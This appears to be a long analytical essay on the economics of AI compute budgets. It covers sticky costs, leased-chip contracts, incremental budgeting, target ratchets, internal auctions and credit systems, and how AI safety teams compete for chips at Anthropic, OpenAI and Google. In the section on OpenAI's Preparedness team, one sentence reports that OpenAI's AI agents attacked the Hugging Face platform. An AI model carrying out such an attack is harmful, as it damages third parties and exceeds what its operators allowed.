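Accountants have studied a similar asymmetry for over twenty years. They call a cost sticky if it rises more when sales grow than it falls when sales shrink. The founding paper, Anderson, Banker and Janakiraman's *Are Selling, General, and Administrative Costs "Sticky"?* (2003), covers 7,629 listed companies over 20 years. Their selling, general and administrative costs, which include office salaries, advertising and head-office expenses, rose by 0.55% on average for each 1% rise in sales but fell by only 0.35% for each 1% drop. If a typical company's sales rose by 10% and then returned to their old level, these costs would end up about 2% higher than before.

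The paper attributes the asymmetry to managers keeping staff and offices they do not currently need, both because dismissing people and hiring again later is expensive and because they hope sales will recover. The asymmetry was smaller over several years, which suggests that managers do make the cuts eventually.

*Cost Structure and Sticky Costs* (Balakrishnan, Labro and Soderstrom, 2014) argues that the standard test can mistake ordinary fixed costs for stickiness. For example, a company might have sales of $100, fixed costs of $50, and a further 50 cents of costs for every dollar of sales. If sales double, its costs rise by half, and if sales halve, its costs fall by a quarter. On the test's logarithmic scale, the response is 0.58 on the way up and 0.42 on the way down. The company's costs therefore look sticky, even though its managers have kept nothing they could have cut.

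This criticism is very relevant to leased chips, where most costs are fixed. The estimates of 0.55 and 0.35 do not apply to these leases because they describe costs that managers could have cut but chose to keep, whereas a take-or-pay contract removes that choice for years. Anthropic says that its compute base "did not fluctuate with in-period demand", so in the short run its contracted costs neither rise nor fall with sales. The asymmetry comes from the short-term compute it can add to that base. No one can estimate how its costs respond to falling sales, since its revenue has been growing very quickly.

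### Demand, returns and easy money

Anthropic also has good reasons to want more compute, the simplest being customer demand. When Anthropic (2026) announced its April commitment to Google and Broadcom, its finance chief said the capacity was necessary to serve exponential growth in customers. Annualised revenue had risen from about $9 billion to over $30 billion in a few months. The company has an interest in describing its orders this way, but it also paid extra for $5 billion of short-term compute, which it is unlikely to have done if it had idle chips.

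High returns to scale would also justify the spending. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic's revenue per dollar of compute rose from $0.40 in early 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. Better models and cheaper serving contributed to the rise, so it does not isolate the effect of adding chips. In the third quarter the ratio fell to about $1.70, judging from the nine-month accounts. Expensive short-term capacity explains at least part of the fall.

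Cheaper loans also make compute spending easier to raise. Lenders would normally want a high return for financing a company as young as Anthropic, but according to Epoch AI, Broadcom and Google lower the cost of the loans by agreeing to absorb part of the losses if a borrower stops paying. Both companies benefit when more of Google's TPU chips are used.

In one such deal, banks and the investment firm Blackstone are providing $63 billion to buy Broadcom equipment that Anthropic will lease. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* (2026), also relaying Fortune, reports that if Anthropic defaults, Broadcom pays the difference between 72.5% of the outstanding amount and the equipment's sale price. So if $40 billion were outstanding and the equipment sold for $20 billion, Broadcom would pay $9 billion and the lenders would lose $11 billion.

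Easy financing can explain why commitments rise, but it also makes them harder to reverse. Google and AMD tie part of their funding to Anthropic's leases or to putting their equipment into service. Amazon provides up to $15 billion in instalments as Anthropic reaches capacity milestones. Anthropic cannot spend this kind of money on salaries or another supplier's chips. Broadcom may also lend Anthropic up to $42 billion for lease payments. The interest rate is 9%, but it rises to 13% if Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions, which is when the company would most want to cut back.

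Demand is enough to explain the rise so far. The contracts create a ratchet, but it is untested because managers have not yet wanted less compute. A calculation by the investor Michael Burry, a sceptic about AI companies, gives a rough idea of when they might. Asianet Newsable reports his finding that Anthropic's revenue must grow by at least 11.6% a month through 2027 to cover its commitments. Revenue grew by 47% in the third quarter, or almost 14% a month, down from 144% in the second quarter. If Burry is right, a modest further slowdown would leave Anthropic with some contracts it no longer wants.

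### Ways down

A developer with too many chips can rent them out. SpaceX, whose AI unit makes the Grok models, has done this on a large scale. According to its share-offering document, quoted in Willison (2026), SpaceX uses its compute for its own AI and gives outside customers access to selected capacity. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, a total of nearly $45 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). By October further agreements had raised the maximum to $120.5 billion, with about $3.1 billion a month due at full delivery.

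SpaceX owns the chips it rents to Anthropic, but a developer that leases its chips would also need the right to sublet them. SpaceX found a customer because Anthropic was short of compute. If demand fell across the industry, many developers would be offering chips at once, and the rent might not cover much more than the electricity.

An analyst at the ratings agency KBRA told Fortune that TPUs carry a higher re-leasing risk than Nvidia's chips because fewer customers can use them. Anthropic's commitments to Broadcom and Google, mostly for TPUs, make up nearly a third of its total commitments.

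Conditional clauses make some compute commitments easier to exit. Once the initial periods end in January and March 2027, Anthropic can leave the SpaceXAI agreements on 90 days' notice, which would save about $37 billion a year at full delivery. SpaceX has the same right, so Anthropic could also lose the capacity when it needs it. Either side can cancel $34.9 billion of the $41.3 billion Lambda commitment if Lambda does not secure its building in time. The April agreement is tied more directly to demand, because part of the expanded TPU capacity depends on Anthropic's continued commercial performance, as Tom's Hardware reported at the time.

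The parties to a contract can renegotiate it even if it has no exit. Corey Quinn, an economist at the cloud-cost firm Duckbill, told CNBC that renegotiation of Anthropic's ten-year agreement with Amazon was "almost a certainty". Anthropic's suppliers Amazon and Google have reason to be flexible, since they own large stakes in the company and would lose both an investment and a customer if it failed. But because Anthropic cannot easily leave, they can ask for concessions such as more shares or a longer term. Spreading the same total over more years would lower next year's bill without reducing what Anthropic owes.

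Late delivery lowers the bill without negotiation. Nscale charges only for capacity that it has delivered and Anthropic has accepted, and Anthropic can cancel instalments that Microsoft fails to deliver. Delays are quite likely because chips and power connections are in short supply. But they help Anthropic only if demand is weak. Observer's *Dario Amodei’s Anthropic IPO Faces a Test Beyond the A.I. Market* (2026) points out that late chips would leave Anthropic unable to serve customers who want to pay.

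Falling share prices could trigger cuts because they make it more expensive to raise money. Mint reports that the Nasdaq index lost 5.3% in October and kept falling in early November, and that Nvidia's shares dropped 13% in a week. Anthropic's commitments still rose, from $895.4 billion in the 2 November amendment to $900.9 billion in the 10 November amendment. It is too early to tell whether the falls led any developer to cut orders. Anthropic could not have left its largest contracts that quickly. A developer that wanted to cut back would probably start by not placing new orders, which is much harder to see than cancelling existing ones.

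### A fixed bill with a movable division

None of these contracts determines how a developer uses the chips, so the developer could reallocate them every day even if its total spending were locked in for ten years. Anthropic treats its compute as one shared resource, and UA.News reports that the company has built software to distribute work across Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD chips. If its compute bill were fixed at $100 million, moving a tenth of the capacity from capability research to safety work would not change the bill.

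The cost of moving chips to safety experiments depends on how else the chips would be used. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic earned almost $7 of revenue for each dollar it spent on serving paying customers, so moving chips is expensive while customers are waiting for capacity. The next customer would probably bring in less than the average, but surely more than the chip costs. If demand falls, the chips have few other uses, and safety experiments need to meet only the low standard in the idle-chip example.

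Safety work also needs people, and a fixed compute bill can reduce the money available for them. A company with $100 million of revenue might spend $60 million on committed compute and $40 million on everything else, mainly staff. If revenue falls by 10% and the company has to break even, it must take the whole $10 million from the $40 million, a 25% cut to the part of the budget that pays researchers. The safety team might then have too few people to run experiments on all its chips.

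## Does last year's budget decide this year's?

If a developer can redivide its chips every day but its safety budget still changes slowly, the cause is inside the company. An obvious possibility is that the company starts each budget from last year's figure, a habit that political scientists studying the US government in the 1960s called incremental budgeting.

### The base and the fair share

Wildavsky (1964), in *Politics of the Budgetary Process*, argued that politics rather than economics determines who gets government money, because economic theory gives officials too little help in choosing between activities. Officials cannot review every programme from scratch each year, so they rely on two expectations. The base is the expectation that a programme will continue at close to its current spending. The fair share is the expectation that each agency will get its usual proportion of any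 increase above the base and bear its part of any cut.

Davis, Dempster and Wildavsky turned the idea into equations in *A Theory of the Budgetary Process* (1966). In the simplest version, an agency requests a fixed percentage of what Congress gave it the year before, and Congress grants a fixed percentage of the request:

x(t) = βy(t−1) + random error

y(t) = αx(t) + random error

Here x is the request and y is the money granted. If an agency always asks for 110% of last year's budget and gets 95% of what it asks for, its budget will grow by 4.5% a year.

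They fitted these equations and some variants to 56 non-defence agencies, using data from 1947 to 1963. The fit was close, with correlations above 0.9 for most agencies. The percentages usually held for years at a time, although some jumped to a new level.

A close fit is weaker evidence of inertia than it looks, because last year's value predicts almost any steadily growing series well. If a developer's managers ignored past budgets and planned from scratch each year, but always concluded that they wanted twice as much compute as the year before, the equations would still fit perfectly. Wanat showed in *Bases of Budgetary Incrementalism* (1974) that artificial numbers, generated without any budgeting habit, could produce similarly high correlations.

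*Policy and Priority in the Budgetary Process* (Natchez and Bupp, 1973) raised a different objection, that an agency's total budget hides what happens to its programmes. At the Atomic Energy Commission, funding for individual programmes rose and fell substantially while the total looked steady. Likewise, a stable research budget at an AI developer could hide large shifts between teams, and a fast-changing one could hide a safety team whose budget follows the same rule every year.

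### A generous raise and a falling share

In a company that grows as quickly as an AI developer, incremental budgeting can shrink a team's share of compute without ever cutting its budget. Suppose a safety team has 5 of a developer's 100 units of compute. Each year it requests 60% more and gets 94% of its request, so its budget grows by about 50%. The developer's total compute quadruples each year, roughly as fast as Anthropic's compute spending grew in the year to mid-2026. The last column shows what the team would have if it instead got a fair share, 5%, of each year's new compute.

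| Year | Total compute | Safety budget with 50% raises | Safety share | Safety budget with a fair share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 5 | 5% | 5 |
| 1 | 400 | 7.5 | 1.9% | 20 |
| 2 | 1,600 | 11.25 | 0.7% | 80 |

After two years the team has more than twice the compute it had at the start, but only a seventh of what its fair share of 5% would have given it. To keep that share, it would need to request at least 300% more every year. That would sound greedy to colleagues who remember last year's request for 60%, even though it would only keep the team's share the same.

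Fast growth can help or hurt safety's share of compute. It helps when managers hand out new chips in the proportions they now want. But if they instead raise each team's past budget by a customary percentage, any team whose raise is smaller than the growth in total compute loses share. If total compute grew by only 20% a year, a 50% raise for safety would lift its share from 5% to 6.25% in the first year.

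Safety's share of compute spending can fall without anyone intending it. If a developer allots each researcher a set number of chips, a team's compute grows only as fast as its staff. Anthropic's headcount rose by about 170% in the year to September 2026, while its spending on compute in the first half of 2026 was 3.8 times that of a year earlier. If a safety team had started with 5% of compute spending, grown in line with the company and kept the same spending on compute per person, its share would have fallen to roughly 3.5%.

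### Why managers hide good results

A budget ratchet is easy to confuse with what economists call the "ratchet effect", a problem with performance targets. *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives* (Weitzman, 1980) analyses enterprises whose planners base next year's target partly on this year's results. A manager who does well earns a reward now but faces a harder target later, so has a reason to hold back.

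An example shows how strong this reason can be. Suppose a manager earns $1 for each unit produced above target, and the planners raise next year's target by half of any excess. One extra unit this year raises next year's target by half a unit. If the manager then returns to normal output, the target is still a quarter of a unit too high the year after and an eighth the year after that. Together, the higher targets reduce the manager's later pay by $1, which cancels the original reward. A manager who values money 10% less for each year of delay still loses about 82 cents of the dollar.

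The calculation assumes that the manager stays in the job. Charness, Kuhn and Villeval (2011), in *Competition and the Ratchet Effect*, ran experiments in which firms could respond to high output by demanding more or cutting pay. The ratchet effect was substantial without competition between firms or between workers, but almost disappeared with it, whether market conditions favoured firms or workers. AI researchers with offers from several developers probably work in a competitive market, so personal targets may not discourage them much.

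A team, however, cannot take its chips to a competitor. *Target ratcheting* (Van der Stede, 2015) links harder targets to the common belief that a department must spend its budget or lose it. A safety team might use 100 chips to monitor AI agents, then find a way to do the same work with 60. If managers base next year's allocation on this year's use, the team may lose 40 chips by reporting the improvement. It could instead keep running the old method, or quietly use the 40 chips for experiments. Managers could avoid this by letting the team keep some of the chips it saves.

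### Targets and budgets that rise more than they fall

Weitzman's planners respond equally to good and bad results. *Ratcheting Effect and the Role of Relative Target Setting* (Aranda, Arellano and Davila, 2013) reports that Leone and Rock (2002) found managers' budget targets rose more after good years than they fell after bad ones. Leone and Rock also found that managers used their accounting discretion to offset temporary gains, presumably so that one lucky year would not permanently raise their targets.

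Aranda and colleagues write the asymmetry as a formula. With different letters, to avoid confusion with the λ of the partial-adjustment model, it is:

growth in target = a + pv + qDv

Here v is the percentage by which the unit beat or missed its target, and a is the percentage by which its target would grow anyway. D is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise, so p measures the response to good results and p + q the response to bad ones. Suppose a is 3%, p is 0.8 and q is −0.5. A unit that beats its target by 10% gets a target 11% higher, while one that misses by 10% keeps the same target.

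One study applied the formula to revenue targets at 376 branches of a travel retailer between 2002 and 2006. Targets responded significantly differently to good and bad years only at branches whose targets were far from what similar branches had achieved. Easy targets rose more after a good year than they fell after a bad one, and hard targets did the reverse. So the company seems to have used the ratchet partly to correct targets that were out of line, rather than simply raising them out of habit.

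A later paper, *The Ratchet Effect*, argues that the usual statistical tests can wrongly show that rising targets have a discouraging effect. It proposes using annual surveys from 2011 to 2019 to test whether good results make managers see their next target as harder to reach.

None of these papers is about how much an organisation spends. *Budget Adjustments in Response to Spending Variances* (Lee and Plummer, 2007) provides the closest evidence on that, using data from 1,034 Texas school districts from 1995 to 2002. When a district overspent, its next budget rose by more than it fell after underspending of the same size, which is a budget ratchet in the full sense. The ratchet was strongest for spending outside the classroom, and in districts that faced little competition or gave voters less influence.

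Lee and Plummer expected to find a ratchet partly because governments have weaker limits on spending than private companies do. An AI developer may therefore have a milder ratchet. A team with a fixed number of chips also cannot overspend as a school district can, because its jobs have to wait once the chips are busy. But a developer that rents extra capacity for an urgent project does overspend, and the team that used the extra chips may come to see them as part of its base. Anthropic's $5 billion of short-term compute in the third quarter of 2026 may provide a test of this if the company reveals which teams used it and how much compute they had a year later.

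### How companies divide money

Companies with several divisions tend to move money from strong divisions to weak ones. Economists had blamed conflicts of interest between headquarters and division managers. Bardolet, Fox and Lovallo (2011), in *Corporate Capital Allocation*, argue that the pattern reflects a more general tendency to split money equally. They connect it to partition dependence, the finding that people spread money fairly evenly over the categories they are given, so changing the categories changes the budget.

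A bias towards splitting budgets evenly favours small categories. Suppose a developer's managers think safety deserves 5% of compute, but move their allocation a fifth of the way towards an equal split. If safety is one of four budget headings, it gets 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 25 = 9%. If safety is only a line inside the research budget, the bias helps research as a whole and may do nothing for safety. Krishna Rao's list of Anthropic's uses of compute has no heading for safety. The one-fifth figure is invented, and the actual bias could be much weaker at a company that reviews its compute daily.

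*How to Put Your Money Where Your Strategy Is* (Hall, Lovallo and Musters, 2012), published by the consultancy McKinsey, examined capital budgets at more than 1,600 US companies between 1990 and 2005. The average correlation between the capital a business unit received in one year and what it received the year before was 0.92, and for a third of the companies it was about 0.99.

These numbers mostly reflect that big units stay big, so they don't prove that last year's budget decides this year's. Suppose a developer gives 100 units of compute to capability research, 50 to customers and 10 to safety. A year later it gives them 150, 60 and 30. Safety's share has doubled from 6.25% to 12.5%, but the correlation between the two years' allocations is still 0.98. A small team's share can change a lot with little effect on the correlation.

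Managers may also still prefer last year's budget split. For example, a car manufacturer's truck business needs more capital than its spare-parts website in most years. McKinsey sells advice on moving resources, so it has some reason to see persistent budgets as a failing.

### AI developers as a test

At company level, AI developers' budgets do not look very incremental. The split between research and serving customers shifted a long way within a year at both OpenAI and Anthropic, in opposite directions. Customary percentage raises could have caused shifts this large only if the percentages differed greatly between the two activities. Inference at OpenAI grew more than fourfold in 2025, while research spending grew by about 60%. That gap is easier to explain by managers responding to demand than by custom.

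This counts against strong inertia in how developers split compute between research and customers, where the sums are large and the people affected have direct access to top executives. It is weaker evidence about safety spending. Executives who can see unserved customers every day have an urgent reason to move chips, but nobody outside a safety team may notice the experiments it didn't run. A developer could easily reallocate its largest budgets freely and still set the small ones by slightly adjusting last year's figure.

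Testing whether last year's budget decides this year's would require several years of figures on individual teams' chips and staff, which outsiders don't have. A developer may well have internal quotas, such as a number of chips per researcher or a limit on each team's hiring. The most important facts would be whether a team's request form starts from last year's figure and who decides what happens to new chips. Rao's account of daily meetings suggests frequent changes at Anthropic, but a team could gain or lose a few chips every day and still end each year with the same percentage increase.

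### OpenAI's Preparedness team

A team's budget base carries over to the next year only if somebody is there to claim it. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July, a few weeks after the company's AI agents attacked the software platform Hugging Face. OpenAI created the team in October 2023 to assess catastrophic risks from its models and design ways to contain them. Infobae's *OpenAI elimina el equipo dedicado a analizar los riesgos* (2026) says the team studied persuasion, cybersecurity, chemical and biological weapons, and models that copy or adapt themselves.

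OpenAI disputes the Financial Times story, which the newspaper has not withdrawn. A spokesperson told The Next Web, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and said that research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) includes the same statement.

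According to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI preparedness team*, both sides agree that senior staff within existing teams are now responsible for areas such as biological and cyber risks. They disagree largely about whether several groups with a common boss still count as a team.

The common boss matters more to the budget than the name does. Suppose the old team had 60 units of compute, and OpenAI moved 30 to a cyber team, 20 to a biology team and 10 to a self-improvement team. On the first day, spending on preparedness would be unchanged. A year later, the head of the cyber team might need chips to protect OpenAI's own systems and to test whether a new model can break into other people's. If she moved 10 units from testing to protection, her total budget would stay the same, and no one would have to approve a cut to preparedness. But if all three leaders report to Jain, Jain can still add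 up the 60 units and defend the total. The base is therefore more likely to survive if OpenAI's own description is accurate than if the Financial Times' is, provided Jain keeps such a total.

The newspaper reported that the company called the change "streamlining" ahead of its planned share offering. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* says Sam Altman had also asked employees to cut back on "side quests" and focus on ChatGPT. Engadget describes the change as staff cuts, but Constantin writes that nobody appears to have lost a job. Neither gives the team's budget or size before or after the change, so the reorganisation may have saved little or no money.

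OpenAI ended Sora, its video app, as part of the same drive, according to Engadget. An executive who asks whether a product should exist at all has abandoned incremental budgeting, at least for that product, and last year's spending gives it little protection. Safety teams can face the same question. A team's existing budget helps it most when managers are arguing about increases, and much less when they are looking for whole activities to drop.

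Last year's budget also has less influence on this year's when the people who remember it leave. ETV Bharat reports that the safety leader Johannes Heidecke, the ethics chief Chloe Bakalar and the chief futurist Joshua Achiam had all recently left OpenAI. Dylan Scandinaro, who ran the Preparedness team after joining from Anthropic, stayed to work on AI that improves itself. A new head of safety might well ask for more than her predecessor did, but she has less reason to treat the old division of the budget as a promise.

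Keeping a team does not guarantee that its work will continue either. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks tracked under its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities. The team still existed then, more than a year before the reported reorganisation. The three areas in OpenAI's August 2026 statement also do not include persuasion.

OpenAI had explicitly promised compute to Superalignment, an earlier safety team that dissolved in 2024, so that case is partly about a broken promise rather than a lost baseline. Microsoft is a closer comparison. The newsletter Platformer reported in March 2023 that Microsoft's ethics and society team had about 30 people at its largest, in 2020. A reorganisation in October 2022 left about seven, most of the others moved elsewhere in the company, and Microsoft eliminated the rest of the team roughly five months later.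 It kept a separate Office of Responsible AI and said its overall investment in the area was growing.

Microsoft's total spending on responsible AI may have risen even as the team's own base budget went to zero. But product managers then set the priorities of the people who moved to product teams, and there is no public count of how many were still doing ethics work a year later. Counting how many of OpenAI's former Preparedness staff are still doing preparedness work in July 2027, and how many chips they use, would show whether their base budget continued after the team ended.

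## What happens when teams compete for the same chips?

A safety team that can't count on last year's budget has to compete with other teams for its chips. Executives can decide how many chips each team gets. The company can also give researchers credits for chip time, which they can trade or pool. Or it can auction the chips, raising the price until teams want no more than are available. These methods overlap, because someone still has to decide how many credits or how much money each team starts with.

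### Google's internal auctions

*Using a Market Economy to Provision Compute Resources Across Planet-wide Clusters* (Stokely, Winget and colleagues, 2009) describes six experimental auctions that Google held over several months to divide computing resources among its engineering teams. The auctions covered processors, memory and disk space, not AI chips. Google had previously charged a fixed price, and some clusters of machines were overcrowded while others had spare capacity.

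Google gave the teams budget dollars, which they could use to buy resources from the company or from each other. Each bid listed the bundles of resources a team would accept and the most it would pay. A program started from a minimum price for each resource and raised the price of anything in short supply until no shortages remained. All winners paid the same unit price for a given resource. Google set higher minimum prices in crowded clusters to encourage teams to leave them. With about 100 bidders and 100 resources, the program found the prices in a few minutes.

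Many teams moved to other clusters. Most bids were for underused clusters, and most offers to sell came from overused ones. Some large teams sold their capacity in the most expensive clusters and went elsewhere, while others paid a large premium to keep growing where they were because moving meant reconfiguring their software. Teams also got better at predicting prices. Over the last three auctions, the median gap between a winning bid and the final price fell from 0.9% to 0.09%.

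A market like this gives teams a reason to release resources they don't need. A safety team that learns to use fewer chips has no reason to hide the improvement if it can sell the spare ones and keep the money. But Stokely and colleagues report that teams also found ways to profit from price differences between auctions, and that Google responded by redesigning its internal budgeting to discourage hoarding and overestimating.

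An auction can also leave chips idle. Suppose a developer auctions 100 chips, and each team wants all the chips it asks for or none:

- The capability team wants 60 chips and would pay up to $3.00 each.
- The product team wants 50 and would pay up to $2.00 each.
- The safety team wants 40 and would pay up to $1.50 each.

At $1.00 the teams want 150 chips, so the price rises. The safety team drops out just above $1.50, but the other two still want 110 chips. Just above $2.00 the product team drops out too, and the auction ends with 60 chips sold. The other 40 stay idle, although the safety team would have bought them at $1.50. Stokely and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure finds workable prices without searching for the best allocation. A sensible company would offer the 40 chips again at a lower price.

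The safety team's bid depends on its budget as well as on the value of its experiments. If executives doubled its budget dollars, it could outbid the product team. Stokely and colleagues don't cover how to allocate budget dollars, which matters more for safety than the auction does. If executives gave each team last year's dollars plus a customary raise, the auction would preserve the old division of resources.

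Some teams can't risk losing an auction, for example because they have to test a model before its release date. *Practical Market-Based Resource Allocation* describes auctions on two shared research networks, where some users were unwilling or unable to accept the uncertainty. Its remedy was a "buy-it-now" option that let them get resources immediately at a higher price.

The same paper proposes a tax on savings. This discourages hoarding, but it could make saving for large experiments harder. A team that earns 10 credits a month needs six months to save 60. If the company takes a tenth of the team's savings each month, the team needs nine.

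### Equal credits at Google Brain

Google Brain, a former Google AI research group, used credits to divide its chips. David Luan, who led engineering at OpenAI and then Google's work on large language models, called the system the "Brain Credit Marketplace" in Latent Space's *Why Google failed to make GPT-3*. Everyone received a credit, and supply and demand determined how many chips it bought. Anyone who wanted to run a giant job had to convince "like 19 or 20 of your colleagues not to do work".

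Ten researchers might each have one credit that buys a tenth of the chips. A training run that needs 60% of the chips takes six credits, so the researcher who proposes it has to persuade five of the other nine to give up their own experiments. If each of the nine independently has a 30% chance of agreeing, the run has only a 10% chance of going ahead. A smaller job that needs 20% of the chips requires only one colleague to agree, and has a 96% chance. The small job is far more likely to happen, even if everyone would agree in hindsight that the large one was the better use of the chips.

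Luan doesn't mention colleagues getting anything in return for their credits. Google's auctions at least let a team sell resources for budget dollars to spend later. A credit market could do something similar by letting researchers lend credits and get them back after the large run, but lenders would have to trust that the market would still exist by then.

Luan thinks Google should have given half of its TPUs to Noam Shazeer, a researcher who already wanted to train a model with a trillion parameters. OpenAI got ahead with GPT-3, its influential 2020 language model. Luan's explanation of why Google fell behind is plausible, but he was at OpenAI during that work, helped make OpenAI's successful bet, and joined Google only later. His account of one success also leaves out the many researchers who have wanted half of a company's chips for ideas that would have failed.

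The credits could be an advantage for a safety team. If 50 of a developer's 1,000 researchers work on safety and every researcher has an equal credit, the team controls 5% of the chips without anyone having to defend its budget. Its share then changes only when the company hires or moves people. Equal credits may have held back Google's language models, but they would protect a small safety team from losing its chips to projects like those. They would also make it hard for the team to run one large experiment.

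Teams still bargain without the credits. In the same interview, one of Luan's hosts said that companies with limited resources always have some kind of marketplace, whether explicit or based on political favours.

### Asking executives for chips

OpenAI also uses the word "credits", but its researchers have to apply to top executives for them, as researchers do at other large technology companies. The Financial Times reported this in February 2026, based on interviews with ten current and former employees, in a story carried by The Irish Times as *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits*. People close to OpenAI said that executives had often refused requests from researchers who did not work on language models, or had given them too little compute to test their ideas.

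The teams working on Sora and on DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, felt neglected. A former senior employee said people doing research outside the company's main priorities felt like second-class citizens. Another person, familiar with OpenAI's research ambitions, said the process became "increasingly political" for anyone outside the central teams. Jerry Tworek, a vice-president of research, wanted to work on models that keep learning from new data. People close to him said OpenAI's leaders rejected his requests for more compute and staff, and he left in January.

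Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, rejected this account. He said long-term, foundational research still accounted for most of the company's "compute and investment", with hundreds of projects that researchers had started themselves.

Both accounts could be true. Long-term research can include work on language models, so it could get the majority Chen describes even if researchers working on anything else were refused. The number of projects is also a poor guide to how many chips they get. If 300 projects each had 0.05% of OpenAI's compute, together they would have 15%.

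Chen's claim of a majority is harder to reconcile with other evidence if he meant all of OpenAI's compute. Epoch AI estimates that all research, long-term or not, used about half of that compute in 2025. Either research's share had risen, or Chen was counting only research compute, or nearly all research qualified as long-term. OpenAI has not published a breakdown that would show which explanation is right.

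The Financial Times account doesn't show that safety researchers were losing out on chips in early 2026. Much safety research is about language models, so it could have been among the favoured work. One departure did involve safety, that of Andrea Vallone, who had led work on how models should behave. Two people familiar with her exit said OpenAI had given her an "impossible" mission to protect users who became emotionally attached to ChatGPT. Neither said a shortage of chips was the problem.

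Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI reassessed compute allocations every quarter, though its former Superalignment safety team still received far less compute than promised. A team that executives turned down in January could ask again in April, so the schedule alone would delay a change by three months at most.

The people who decide may have changed since then. *OpenAI's executive exodus has one big winner* says that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, has gained control of all four arms of the company as other executives have left. Machine Heart's *What Is OpenAI Racing to Achieve Under Compute Constraints?* relays an interview in which Brockman described a strict ranking of projects. Only two were at the top, a personal assistant and an AI agent that does difficult work for users, and OpenAI did not have enough compute to support both fully. With one person making most of the decisions,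 Brockman could move chips to safety quickly, but a team that failed to persuade him would have few other people to ask.

Krishna Rao gave a friendlier account of how Anthropic allocates compute in a May 2026 interview. In Sozai's transcript, he says each team explains what it would do with more compute, and the company then has an "open and frank discussion" about the return on investment. He describes the process as collaborative rather than zero-sum.

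A finance chief would naturally describe his own company's meetings this way, and nobody from a team that lost chips has given a public account to compare with his. Even if the discussions are polite, giving chips to one team on any given day leaves fewer for the others. His account suggests that a safety team would need to bring an estimate of its return to the meeting.

### Lobbying, picking winners and supporting the weak

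Economists have several theories of what happens when parts of a company compete for money. In *An Economic Approach to Influence Activities in Organizations* (1988), Paul Milgrom and John Roberts studied the time employees spend trying to sway decisions, which is part of what economists now call influence costs.

Suppose two teams want 20 spare chips. If neither lobbies, each gets 10. If only one team spends a week on a persuasive presentation, it gets 15. So both teams spend a week on presentations, each still gets 10, and the company loses two weeks of research.

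A company can reduce lobbying by deciding less often or by following a fixed rule, so some budget inertia may be deliberate. Fixing each team's chips for a year could waste some capacity, but it would let researchers stop preparing requests. The theory predicts more lobbying at a company that reallocates chips every day, unless the daily changes are small or the managers are hard to sway.

Jeremy Stein's *Internal Capital Markets and the Competition for Corporate Resources* (1997) argues, more optimistically, that a company's headquarters can create value by moving scarce money from weaker projects to stronger ones, which Stein called winner-picking. This works best if headquarters oversees projects similar enough to compare. Two ways to train a language model are fairly easy to compare, but either is hard to compare with an experiment on whether a model would deceive its users.

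David Scharfstein and Stein reached a gloomier conclusion in *The Dark Side of Internal Capital Markets* (2000). In their model, managers of weak divisions lose less by neglecting their normal work, so they spend more time lobbying. A chief executive may then placate them with bigger investment budgets at the expense of stronger divisions. If this happened at an AI developer, less successful research teams would get more chips than their results justified.

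The reports about OpenAI fit winner-picking best. Executives moved resources towards language models and away from video, images and other research, the opposite of what Scharfstein and Stein's theory predicts. Machine Heart also reports that OpenAI moved compute from Sora to other models. Luan's view that a research leader should steer resources towards ideas that are working and start disbanding the rest is also close to Stein's winner-picking theory.

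It is unclear whether OpenAI favored the right projects. People familiar with Tworek's dispute told the Financial Times that the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, disagreed with Tworek's scientific approach and thought the existing design of language models was more promising. Both men were predicting the results of unfinished research, and if Tworek was right, OpenAI moved chips away from work that would have succeeded.

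The complaint that OpenAI had become political is some evidence of influence costs, but the person who made it may have been on the losing side. No one has measured how much time researchers spend on requests. Under Google Brain's credit system, researchers probably lobbied colleagues instead of executives. A researcher who needed 20 credits had to convince 19 colleagues, whereas a researcher at OpenAI might have had to convince only one or two executives.

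Anthropic's minimum level of compute for model development is harder to classify. Customers would pay for more of this compute, so the minimum moves chips from a part of the business that earns money now to one that doesn't. Outsiders can't yet tell whether Anthropic is picking a winner, because better models will later earn more than those customers would have paid, or subsidising its researchers.

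### Three teams with different measured returns

Winner-picking can shrink a team's share quickly even if managers never cut its budget. In the example below, three teams start with 10 units of compute each. Every round, managers measure each team's return and raise its budget by that percentage. The first team has a measured return of 50%, the second 20% and the third zero.

| Round | Team with 50% return | Team with 20% return | Team with no measured return | Share of third team |
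|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10 | 33% |
| 1 | 15.0 | 12.0 | 10 | 27% |
| 2 | 22.5 | 14.4 | 10 | 21% |
| 3 | 33.8 | 17.3 | 10 | 16% |
| 4 | 50.6 | 20.7 | 10 | 12% |

After four rounds, the first team has 62% of the compute, the second has 25% and the third has 12%. If the company reviews budgets every quarter, four rounds take a year. The third team still has all 10 of its original units because total compute has grown from 30 units to about 81. If the total had stayed at 30 and the shares had changed in the same way, the third team would have only 3.7 units.

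This rule also preserves the effects of luck. Suppose two teams are equally good, but in the first round one has a measured return of 50% and the other 20%. If their returns are identical from then on, the lucky team will always have 25% more compute than the other. The gap could widen, because a team with more chips can run more experiments and so show more results at the next review.

A careful manager would avoid part of this problem by asking what each team would do with its next chip. Suppose a team earns a 90% return on its first 10 units but only 10% on the next 10. Its average return is 50%, but the next unit should still go to another team that earns a steady 20%. Rao says that teams at Anthropic discuss what they would do with the compute, which seems like the right question.

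### What safety teams can show

The return on some research is easy to measure. Modern Descartes' *Why did Google Brain exist?* gives the example of improving training methods, which is directly profitable because it lowers the compute cost of reaching a given level of performance. If such work cuts the cost of a $100 million training run by 10%, the team can claim to have saved $10 million.

A safety team often has to claim credit for incidents that did not happen. Suppose it uses 10 units of compute each round and cuts the chance of a serious incident from 10% to 5%. If the company would lose the equivalent of 300 units in such an incident, the team saves it 15 units per round on average. That is a 50% return, equal to that of the best team in the table.

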